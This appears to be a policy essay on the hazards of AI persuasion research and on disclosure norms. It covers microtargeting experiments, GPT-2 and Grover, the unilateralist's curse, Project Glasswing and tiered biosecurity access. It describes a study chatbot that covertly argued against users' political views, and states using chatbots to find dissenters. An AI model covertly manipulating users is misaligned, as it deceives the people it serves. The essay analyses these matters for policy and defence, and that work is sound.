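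In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) measured opinions directly. GPT-4 wrote some participants a message tailored to facts about them, such as their age and politics. Others received a generic message, or one tailored to facts that were wrong. The accurately tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 points, the generic ones by 6.20 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. The difference between the accurately tailored and generic messages could easily be chance, and giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader didn't make its messages more persuasive. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with critics that the study did not prove AI tailoring ineffective, since it had tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

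The wrongly tailored messages were about half as effective as the generic ones, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A government whose citizens hide their opinions might therefore do better to send everyone the same message if its profiles are often wrong.

The best evidence for tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people held short online debates against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Compared with human opponents who had no such data, GPT-4 with the data raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2 percent (95 percent confidence interval 26.0 to 160.7). This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was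 more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time.

Without personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9 percent, which could be due to chance. The two results suggest that personal data improved GPT-4's odds by about 49 percent (1.812 ÷ 1.219). The same data did not measurably help human opponents.

That looks far bigger than the 0.43 points in the 2025 experiments, but only 150 people faced each version of GPT-4, so the estimate is very uncertain. Salvi and colleagues also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. A model can't persuade people by piling up facts in so little space, so picking the right argument for the listener may matter more.

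I put more weight on the larger study, which also used richer data. In some versions, the model or its reward model had the participant's own explanation of their view and nine further details. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using this information, and none added more than a point. Their overall estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, so personalisation probably does help, but its benefit is only about a twentieth of the effect of the conversation itself. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

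A propagandist can also use personal data to choose whom to approach. In the 2025 experiments, people who initially disagreed moved by 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 points for all participants. Talking only to opponents would therefore raise the average shift by 5.8 points, more than 13 times the gain from tailoring. Opponents moved more partly because they had more room to move on the scale, but they are the people a government would want to reach if it were trying to win over its critics.

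### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

All these experiments showed a persuasive message to people who had agreed to take part. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states and gave them four weeks to get used to a chatbot built for the study.

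For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them had a version that covertly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It did so only when a conversation offered a natural opening. The others had an ordinary version, and 632 of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The eight-week covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, these effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the covert campaign may have had no effect.

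One reason is that people rarely discussed subjects that let the chatbot bring up the policy. It did so in about 3.4 percent of its conversations, and four in ten people never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But this explains only part of the difference. Being assigned the biased chatbot raised a person's chance of hearing its argument by 51 percentage points. If hearing the argument had as large an effect as the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18 standard deviations (0.36 × 0.51), roughly five times what the researchers found.

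The covert message was also weak. The chatbot typically wrote 54 words about the policy in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 words in the open conversation. A propagandist who wants to stay hidden has to be brief, and so can't use the long, fact-filled argument that works best.

Knowing that a message is meant to persuade them doesn't seem to protect people much. Participants could tell that the open chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it persuaded them anyway. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, showed people pop-up warnings about tailored political advertisements, and the advertisements kept a persuasive advantage. But suspicion may drive people away. Users of the covert chatbot rated it as more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend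 it.

This helps explain why survey experiments find such large effects. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Surveys guarantee the first step because researchers pay participants to receive the message. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most of this research also does not examine whether people consider such outreach legitimate.

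The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their 2026 participants again after five to ten months, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations disappeared within about four and a half months. A government that wanted lasting change would have to keep persuading the same people, and these experiments don't show whether the effects of repeated long conversations accumulate.

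### What changes under an authoritarian government

Most participants in these studies were paid volunteers in Britain and the United States. They could look up a claim, hear the other side and give an honest answer without risking arrest. The effects could be quite a bit larger or smaller in a dictatorship.

If citizens have no rival sources, nobody corrects the chatbot's claims, and its effects might last longer. But people who have learned to distrust official information may discount anything they suspect comes from the state, however many facts it contains.

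A security service may also have far more information about a person than any survey collects. The tailoring experiments used details such as age, education and political views, so they don't show what a model could do with someone's private messages, debts and medical records. So far, extra details have not made messages much more persuasive, but knowing that a man's brother is in prison is very different from knowing that he is 45 and has a degree. Such private information is probably more useful for threatening him than for persuading him.

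Frightened citizens hide their opinions, so the government also can't tell whether its messages work. A reward model trained on their answers would learn only which opinions are safe to express. This may not matter to the government when it only wants outward agreement.

Propagandists may also have goals that a persuasion experiment would not measure. Flooding a discussion with irrelevant comments can make it useless to dissidents without changing anyone's opinion. Distraction works if people argue about something else instead. Neither requires a very persuasive model or personal profiles, since cheap, varied text would be enough.

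Personalised AI propaganda may sow doubt more easily than it wins converts. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which personalised conversations made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that AI could strengthen those beliefs. This effect would be more useful to a government that wants its critics to hesitate and stay at home than to one that wants enthusiastic supporters.

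A chatbot could also find dissenters. Before many of the conversations, Hackenburg's team asked participants to explain their opinions in their own words, as a good persuader would. A state chatbot that did the same would give the police a list of critics and their reasons, even if a study found that it changed nobody's mind.

### Which know-how would add most

The experiments weaken the case for treating tailoring methods as the main hazard. A government that already had a working chatbot would gain more from almost every other improvement in the table than from tailoring. The easiest is telling the model to argue with facts, which anyone can do without secret know-how.

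Records of conversations that show how much each one changed the participant's opinion are more valuable, because they can be used to train a reward model. But the gain of 2.32 points probably overstates what they would add today. It came from open-weight models with only basic training in conversation, whereas models that companies had already refined gained 0.63. The leading open-weight models of 2026 come with extensive post-training, so I expect a gain closer to the lower figure.

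Those models are persuasive without special training. Before their main study, Velez and colleagues ran a trial with 1,000 people in which a single conversation with DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, moved opinion on basic income by 0.56 standard deviations. A mid-sized autocracy, the actor that best fits the propaganda example, can already download that model, so another paper on persuasive prompting would add little to what it can do.

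Such a government lacks people who are willing to talk to its chatbot at length. Most of the difference between 1 point and 21 came from getting people into a real conversation about the subject. Research on what makes people return to a chatbot every day and confide in it could therefore be more useful to a propagandist than research on tailoring, even though the researchers may be building a tutor or a companion and would not think of their work as persuasion research.

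### Whether persuasion research is hazardous to publish

A propaganda ministry that reads about these experiments would learn to spend less on psychological profiles and more on long, factual conversations. This is an idea hazard, but probably a modest one, because the ministry would still have to reach an audience.

The underlying data pose a larger risk. Hackenburg and colleagues published their analysis code and 24 example conversations. They withheld the remaining transcripts under a UK AI Security Institute policy, because transcripts often contain personal data and because somebody could use transcripts labelled with their effects to train persuasion models. In their *Science* paper on the 2025 experiments, the same group gave only privacy as the reason for withholding the conversation logs.

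Withholding the transcripts probably wouldn't stop a state for long. Replacing the reward model's 56,283 conversations, at nine minutes each, would take about 8,400 hours and cost about £100,000 at £12 an hour, roughly what the 2026 study paid its participants. A ministry could afford this, and a front company could recruit people abroad who would answer honestly. A small extremist group might not manage it, so withholding the transcripts does more to stop poorer groups. Data from British volunteers might also be a poor guide to what persuades people in another country and language.

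Velez and colleagues printed their chatbot's covert instruction in full. This seems reasonable, because the instruction is short, ordinary English that any propagandist could have written, and it barely worked in their experiment. People who check commercial chatbots for hidden bias can also use it as an example.

The same reasoning supports publishing effect sizes, prompts and analysis code while withholding labelled transcripts and trained reward models. The case for withholding them is much stronger when the participants resemble the people a government wants to reach. A file showing which arguments persuaded several thousand Iranian exiles to give up political activity would be far more dangerous than one showing which arguments persuaded British volunteers about tax policy.

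## Whether publishing helps defenders more than attackers

A propaganda ministry may learn from a paper on persuasive chatbots how to argue with facts, but social media companies and exile groups may also learn from it what to look for. The offence-defence balance of knowledge is whether disclosing it helps attackers or defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe used the idea to test a belief that many AI researchers had borrowed from computer security, that openness makes everyone safer. They concluded tentatively that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases. Their test leaves out the other benefits of science, so a paper may deserve publication even if publishing it harms security.

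### What defenders need from a publication

Publishing knowledge helps defenders only if they don't already have it. They benefit from learning about one of a system's many hidden weaknesses, but they don't need a paper to point out a technology's single obvious misuse. Defenders may also be the most likely to make the discovery themselves. Facebook, for example, employs many AI researchers, so it might understand a new kind of machine-written spam before most spammers did. In that case, attackers would learn more from publication than Facebook would.

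If defenders do learn something, the benefit depends on how many more people start working on a fix, whether a fix exists, and what it costs to spread. The owner of a website can change its code once and protect every visitor. Replacing locks or changing habits takes action by a great many people. A rough formula shows how much this matters:

**share of harm prevented = chance that defenders learn something new × chance that they find a fix × share of targets the fix reaches**

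With invented figures, a software flaw might score 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.51. A weakness in door locks might score 0.90 × 1.00 × 0.05 = 0.045, because hardly anyone pays for the available fix.

Publication also increases the number of attacks. Total harm stays the same when the proportional increase in attacks equals the share of harm prevented divided by the share not prevented. For the software flaw, that is 0.51 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 1.04, so publication would still reduce harm slightly if attacks doubled. For the locks, it is 0.045 ÷ 0.955 ≈ 0.047, so a 5 percent rise in burglaries would make publication harmful.

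### Four kinds of weakness

Shevlane and Dafoe's examples differ mainly in whether a cheap fix exists.

| Case | What defenders learn | Is there a fix? | How it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | A weakness they may have missed | Usually, often within weeks | Automatic updates |
| Master-key locks | That one ordinary key can reveal the master key | Only replacing the system | By hand, building by building |
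| Uranium enrichment | Almost nothing useful for protection | No | There is nothing to spread |
| AI-written text | How convincing the text is and how to spot some of it | Partial | Quickly on platforms, slowly among readers |

Computer security researchers usually tell a program's maker about a flaw privately and publish later. Anthropic describes the convention as publishing 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available if that comes first. Secrecy offers limited protection because attackers often find such flaws themselves, and an update removes the flaw completely.

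In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze applied the same openness to locks. Many offices, hotels and blocks of flats have a master key that opens every door, and Blaze published a way to work out the master key from the key to a single door. He acknowledged that the only fully effective remedy was to give up master keys. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. A tenant who read the paper could at least stop relying on the lock, but a burglar with a key to one flat could use the method to make a master key.

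Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped attackers more than defenders. India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities, but centrifuge designs would not have helped them build better bunkers. Basic facts about the size of a nuclear explosion and the danger of fallout would have helped with civil defence, and a government could have published those without explaining how to enrich uranium.

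### Weaknesses in social life

AI-written text is harder to classify because it takes advantage of how people deal with one another. In 2019 criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited a human weakness, the useful and deeply ingrained habit of recognising people by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that such weaknesses are, on average, harder to patch than those in software. Some are still manageable. For example, a company can require staff to ring back on a known number before they transfer money.

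Persuasion is especially hard to defend against. In the experiments on chatbots, long arguments full of facts were the most persuasive. Someone who learned to resist every such argument would be safer from propaganda but would also dismiss good evidence. Similarly, a general warning that text may be fake can make people distrust true information.

Detection could help defenders by letting a platform remove machine-written propaganda before anyone read it. But a system that detected cloned voices would have to monitor people's calls and would sometimes flag a real caller. Attackers can also train their models to evade a detector they have access to. The value of detection was a central issue in the first big dispute about publishing a language model.

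### The GPT-2 dispute

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained to predict the next word on 8 million web pages. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI released a much smaller version and a paper, but withheld the full model, the training code and the data.

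OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications. The comparison was weak in one respect, because no software company was writing a patch during the delay.

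OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. In the meantime, it shared the larger models with selected partners. Researchers at Cornell found that people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version released in August. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted it could not know of every threat.

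Some outsiders supported the caution. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could not progress sustainably unless developers considered how people might misuse their models. Many others thought the delay was a publicity stunt or a betrayal of academic norms.

The two Brown University students who copied GPT-2 had no previous experience with language models. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. The students reused much of the code and many of the settings that the Grover team had published a few months earlier. Their success shows that GPT-2 was easy to copy by August 2019, and that what one group publishes can help others reproduce a model that another group has withheld.

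Richard Socher, then Salesforce's chief scientist, continued to favour open release even as his reasons changed. He first criticised OpenAI for delaying the release of GPT-2 because he thought such models were not dangerous. Salesforce then released CTRL, which was slightly larger than GPT-2, all at once. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* accepted that people could misuse the model, and argued that researchers therefore needed access to study the threat and guard against it. Someone could consistently move from the first argument to the second after learning more about the danger. But if a model should be released whether or not it is dangerous, it is hard to see what evidence would justify withholding it.

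### Grover and the case for detection

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) provided the best evidence that releasing a generator helps defenders. When the paper's model, Grover, rewrote real propaganda, readers' average rating of its trustworthiness rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3. But a detector built from Grover itself distinguished Grover's articles from human ones with 92 percent accuracy, compared with around 70 percent for other detectors and 50 percent for guessing. Zellers and colleagues concluded that if developers keep generators private, "there will be little recourse against adversarial attacks".

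Rowan Zellers gave two further reasons for releasing the model in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*: existing models were not good enough to do much damage without extensive human help, and serious adversaries could afford to train their own. Grover cost about $25,000 to train, plus $10,000 to collect the data.

The Grover team and OpenAI behaved more alike than their arguments suggest. The Grover team published its code and smaller models but at first gave the largest model only to researchers who applied. More than 30 groups received it. Zellers disliked having to invent the rules alone and wanted the field to agree on norms that discouraged releasing attacks without defences.

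The detection results also support a more limited release than the team wanted. Grover's advantage as a detector came partly from its size. A version no bigger than the best rival detectors was 79.5 percent accurate on the largest Grover's articles. In another test, a detector trained on only 16 to 256 articles by the largest model did no better than guessing, but adding thousands of articles by a smaller Grover raised its accuracy to about 78 percent. So defenders can learn a good deal from a weaker model and samples of text.

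OpenAI had published such samples in May 2019, about 250,000 from each version of GPT-2. Its detector used RoBERTa, a smaller model of a different type, and caught about 95 percent of the full model's output. Defenders evidently didn't need to build a detector from the generator itself.

OpenAI still judged 95 percent accuracy too low for a detector to work alone, and the arithmetic supports that. Suppose a platform carries a million posts a day, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and a detector correctly classifies 95 percent of each kind. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so about 84 percent of the flagged posts would come from people.

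### What later years showed

Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and has since moved to Anthropic, reviewed the episode five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He found that every misuse OpenAI had predicted did happen, but mostly with far better models that came out much later. He also thought the effects had been less significant than expected. The most disruptive use was mass-producing low-grade content to make money, which OpenAI had not listed.

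Clark's explanation is that OpenAI had imagined what an evil version of itself would do with GPT-2, but few organisations had that much skill, and misuse grew only when the technology became very easy to use. Clark also suspects that withholding GPT-2 provoked more people to replicate it than an ordinary release would have. Nobody can test this, but it is plausible, since the Brown students said openly that they wanted to make a point.

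The critics were right that GPT-2 posed little immediate danger. The clearest evidence is that no wave of misuse followed when OpenAI removed the restriction in November 2019. But the critics were too hopeful about detection. In January 2023 OpenAI released a tool to recognise text from many AI models. In the company's tests, it caught only 26 percent of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human text. OpenAI withdrew it six months later. By then, ordinary people were using chatbots to write, so even a perfect detector couldn't have distinguished propaganda from legitimate machine-written text.

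Clark also estimated, using cautious figures for both years, that the cost of training a model like GPT-2 had fallen from about $100,000 to $500. Clark concluded that you "cannot control a technology" that gets so much cheaper. A 200-fold fall in five years means that the cost halved about every eight months. At that rate, a group with $5,000 would have had to wait nearly three years to train its own GPT-2, while a ministry with $100,000 could have done so immediately. Clark's figures show that withholding a model delays poorer groups, but not that the delay is worthless.

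### The case for openness

The GPT-2 dispute was about security, but openness also matters because outsiders can check a company's claims only if they can see the evidence. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic withheld details about a restricted hacking model and expected people to trust it. Schneier also disputes that the model finds flaws better than other models do, which anyone could test if it were public. A company can partly address these objections by giving selected researchers access, though it may choose friendly ones, or by publishing results without the dangerous details. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has found, which its critics have found useful.

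Safety research needs openness too. The US government's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, argued that open models are essential for academic research because rigorous experiments often require access to the weights. Zellers had similarly argued that a restricted research environment would probably either fail to stop misuse or hamper work on defences. Samples of a model's output were a good substitute for the weights in detection research, but researchers need the weights themselves to examine a model's internal workings or see how easily its safeguards can be removed.

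The Action Plan also pointed out that start-ups can build on open models without depending on one supplier, and that businesses and governments can use them on data they cannot send to an outside company. These large benefits are a strong reason not to restrict general-purpose models lightly. They matter much less for a narrow hazard, such as a file showing which messages made exiles give up politics. Few people have a legitimate use for that file, so withholding it does little harm.

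Openness can also prevent a few companies or governments from controlling a powerful technology. Clark warns that governments rarely return powers, and opposed several proposals that would make open models harder to release. This may be the best argument for openness, but it is weaker in the propaganda case. A ministry and a dissident can download the same model, but this doesn't give them equal power, because only the ministry also has police records, a data centre and control of the television news.

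Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who advised the American government, argued in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) that secrecy weakens the country that practises it. Secrecy shields a programme from criticism that would expose its mistakes, and it lets insiders protect their own positions. An AI laboratory that keeps its work secret can likewise overlook flaws that outside experts would have noticed. Kantrowitz's argument is stronger against keeping whole programmes secret for years than against leaving a few details out of a paper whose main claims everyone can examine.

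Bostrom also warned that restrictions on information often serve special interests. A company that withholds its methods as too dangerous to publish also keeps them from its competitors. But publication can serve special interests too. Salesforce advertised CTRL as the largest publicly released language model, which was good publicity. It is therefore better to ask a company for its specific reasons, whether it publishes or withholds, than to assume that either choice is disinterested.

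Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) argues that the effects of openness depend partly on what a laboratory is open about. Bostrom expected the short-term effects to be mostly good. In the long run, sharing safety techniques and being open about goals also looked good, but openness about source code, scientific results and perhaps capabilities could make the race between developers so close that none could adopt a safety measure that slowed it down without falling behind. The distinction is useful because a laboratory can publish a way to make models refuse dangerous requests without publishing the recipe for its best model. It is harder to apply to defences that also help attackers, as Grover's detector did.

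### Using a delay to prepare

If poorer groups will eventually get a capability anyway, developers withhold it to gain time. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that society should use this time to reduce the harm the capability will do after it spreads. They note that the cost of matching GPT-3 fell to about a tenth after two years, and that 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 required by 2024. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites a projection that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. As costs fall, rules restricting a capability would eventually have to cover small companies and private citizens, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable.

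Bernardi and colleagues describe three ways people can intervene after a capability has spread, which they call avoidance, defence and remedy. For example, a criminal might use AI to write emails that trick a company's employees into revealing passwords. Avoidance means making the attack harder or riskier to attempt. The company can hide its employees' contact details, for instance, and the police can make the attack riskier. If the emails arrive anyway, defences such as training and software warnings can stop employees from falling for them. If someone does give away a password, the remedy is to limit the damage, which may be easier if the company has already planted false documents among the real ones.

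Adaptation also makes openness safer. A society that can cope with fake voices doesn't need to restrict voice software as tightly, so it gets more of the software's benefits. Adaptation should therefore appeal to both sides of the dispute, although it offers little for threats like enriched uranium, which have no good defence.

The delay may also be shorter than planned. Stability AI initially offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service and intended to release the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the weights leaked after 12 days. Defenders who had planned three months of work would have completed little of it by then.

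### How defenders used early access in 2026

Anthropic tried this approach on a large scale in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to its restricted model Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the existing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported at least 129,000 verified flaws by October.

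Repairs were much slower. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has followed Anthropic's public records since the launch.

| Date of count | Flaws Anthropic reported finding | Marked as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| September 8, 2026 | 26,153 | 202 |
| November 9, 2026 | 37,966 | 217 |

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in September, about five months after the project began, fewer than 1 percent of the recorded flaws were marked as fixed. By the end of that month, Zhipu's open-weight model had roughly matched Mythos Preview at building attacks, so the defenders' head start had largely run out. Over the next two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

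These figures probably make the project look worse than it was. They may leave out repairs that partners made to their own software, and Anthropic had not updated its ledger between May and early September. Some findings were also not real problems. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Even so, the gap between the number of findings and the number of fixes is too large for these factors to explain fully.

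A model can search thousands of programs at once, but the bottleneck is the people who have to confirm each flaw, write a repair that doesn't break anything and get users to install it. Many important programs depend on a few volunteers. Experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* also consider repair the bottleneck. A future head start would be more useful if the company paid maintainers and delivered tested repairs with its reports.

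Keeping an unrepaired flaw secret is also less reliable protection when many people have similar tools. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) expects many more cases where several organisations must coordinate the disclosure of one problem, because AI-assisted researchers are auditing the same basic code. If two friendly teams find the same flaw within a month, a hostile team may find it too.

AI has also weakened the software analogy by making it easier to work out an attack from a published fix, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. Suppose a million computers need an update, and every ten days half of those still waiting install it. After 45 days, about 44,000 are still exposed, so an attacker who needs a specialist and six weeks to understand the fix has few targets left. An attacker who uses a model to understand it in a day can still reach about 933,000 computers. Publishing the fix is still necessary,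 but defenders now need to install updates much faster to keep their advantage.

### Preparing for personalised propaganda

Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to election manipulation. Their suggestions include criminal penalties, checks that social media users are human, public awareness campaigns, labels showing where content came from, and investigations or even a new vote if manipulation succeeds. All of these need courts, platforms or officials that the propagandist doesn't control, but a dictatorship targeting its own citizens controls most of these institutions. Publishing a method that works only on people under a dictatorship's control would therefore do little for defenders, much like publishing a centrifuge design.

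Exiles are better placed because the country where they live can prosecute people who threaten them, and a few large companies run most of the platforms that a hostile government would use. A laboratory that discovered a dangerous persuasion method could warn those companies privately and give them time to prepare, as security researchers do with software makers. Platforms can act quickly when they know what to look for, as they apparently did in the Takaichi campaign.

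Private messages are harder to protect. A company that runs an encrypted messaging app can block known accounts, but it can't search users' messages for threatening text. The exiles would have to recognise the tactic themselves, and they can't do that unless somebody tells them how it works. A plain description, without the software or data behind the tactic, would give them most of what they need.

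## Who decides what is withheld, and by what means

A laboratory can tell exiles about a persuasion tactic and keep the software behind it private. But if four other laboratories have written the same software, any one of them can release it to the public.

### The unilateralist's curse

A group in this position tends to publish too often, even if every member is careful and cares only about the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named the problem and gave a simple model of it in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

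Suppose several researchers have found the same hazardous method, and publishing it would do more harm than good. The true value of publication is −1, on a scale where zero means that the harm and the good are equal. Nobody knows this value, so each researcher estimates it and publishes if the estimate is positive. Each estimate has a random error, which follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. A lone researcher publishes by mistake only if the error is greater than +1, which happens 16 percent of the time.

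Five researchers keep the method private only if all five avoid this mistake. The chance of that is about 42 percent (0.84⁵), which leaves a 58 percent chance that at least one of them publishes. With ten researchers, the chance of publication rises to 82 percent. A larger group has more chances for somebody to be badly wrong, even if its members are no more reckless, and the person with the highest estimate of the value of publishing decides for everyone. Similarly, the winning bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

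Bostrom and colleagues give an example from Australia, where many people could have introduced wild rabbits before 1859 but hardly anyone did. Thomas Austin, a landowner, then imported a dozen or two for hunting, expecting that they "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The model assumes that the researchers' errors are independent. Researchers trained in the same field may share blind spots, which makes a lone outlier less likely but also makes their agreement less reassuring. The model also leaves out self-interest, which probably makes the problem worse in science, where people win prizes for being first.

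### Ways to lift the curse

The researchers could share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. But they may not know who else has the method, and telling one another about it may be the disclosure they disagree about.

A researcher who can't contact the others can still allow for the possibility of being the most optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate of the value of publishing should be before a researcher acts on it, assuming publication was as likely to be good as bad before anyone studied the question. With four researchers, each should publish only if their estimate is above 1. In the example, this threshold reduces the chance of a mistaken publication from 50 percent to 9 percent. If publication were truly worth +1, at least one of the four would still publish 94 percent of the time.

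The researchers can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". They might follow an existing law or custom, or hold a vote. If a vote is impossible, each can imagine how it would go and act accordingly. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombining DNA until they had discussed its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

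The table below applies the same model to five researchers under different rules.

| Rule | Chance of publishing if it is worth −1 | Chance of publishing if it is worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish alone | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| A majority must agree | 3% | 97% |
| The group averages its estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Everyone must agree | Under 0.1% | 42% |

The last row shows the reverse of the curse. When any one person can block a disclosure, a useful disclosure is blocked 58 percent of the time, because the most pessimistic person decides. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A warning to exiles could be blocked in the same way if it needed approval from every co-author, the university's lawyers, the funder and a partner company. Requiring unanimous consent can therefore leave the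 exiles without a warning they need, even though it may look cautious.

Who gets a vote also matters. If only the people able to publish the method can vote, the group excludes anyone who stopped working on it because it looked too dangerous, as well as the people it would harm.

The main objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people cite the curse especially when they want to stop others from acting. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg, and that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures.

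The objection is much weaker for technical know-how than for evidence of wrongdoing. Officials who hide a failing war have a motive to outvote a colleague who would expose them, but five laboratories with the same persuasion software have no such shared motive to hide it. Mistakenly withholding the software is also easier to correct than mistakenly publishing it, because the laboratories can publish it later but can't take it back.

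### Seven means of restriction

A group that has decided against full publication still has to choose what to do instead.

| Means | What it protects against | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Not doing the work | Theft and leaks, since there is nothing to take | Somebody else does the work, and defenders learn nothing |
| Delay | Attackers who would be ready before defenders | Defenders don't use the time, or another group publishes |
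| Leaving out details | Readers who can't fill the gaps | Good engineers or AI agents fill them |
| Telling defenders first | Attacks before a repair is ready | The warning leaks, or the repair is slow |
| Tiered access | Anonymous and casual misuse | An approved user leaks the material, or an impostor gets approval |
| Hosted access | Modified copies and unmonitored use | Fake accounts and distillation |
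| Removing hazardous material from training data | A model that has learned dangerous facts | Users supply the facts themselves |

These means work best in combination, as a case from biology shows. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for anything dangerous. In late 2023, Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins, such as the poison ricin, so that this software often missed them. Without this research, the design tools would still have been available, but the screening companies would not have known about the weakness.

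According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025), the researchers then worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others to test the weakness and write fixes. They published in *Science* in October 2025, after the industry had widely adopted the fixes. The delay was useful because a fairly small number of companies ran the screening software and could update it. All the tests were done on computers, so the researchers did not show that the redesigned proteins would be poisonous.

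### Tiered access

Publishing the full data and code behind the *Science* paper would still have shown an attacker which redesigned proteins had escaped detection. Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation, therefore set up tiered access, which means giving hazardous details only to vetted people and publishing the rest.

A researcher who wants the restricted material tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do with it. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. The material falls into several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the complete software, and approved users sign an agreement that includes a promise to keep it secret. The rules allow IBBIS to release material once the danger has passed, and provide for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS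 an endowment to run the system permanently. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

In July 2026, many of the same researchers published a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler et al., 2026), which tested whether an attacker could evade the repaired software by ordering a redesigned gene in short pieces. Two of the four screening tools reliably caught pieces as short as 50 DNA letters without further changes, and the other two improved after updates. The team again put its data under IBBIS's control. The follow-up shows that restricting data need not stop a line of research, but this team already had the data. Stronger evidence would be an outside group obtaining the data and finding a mistake in the original work.

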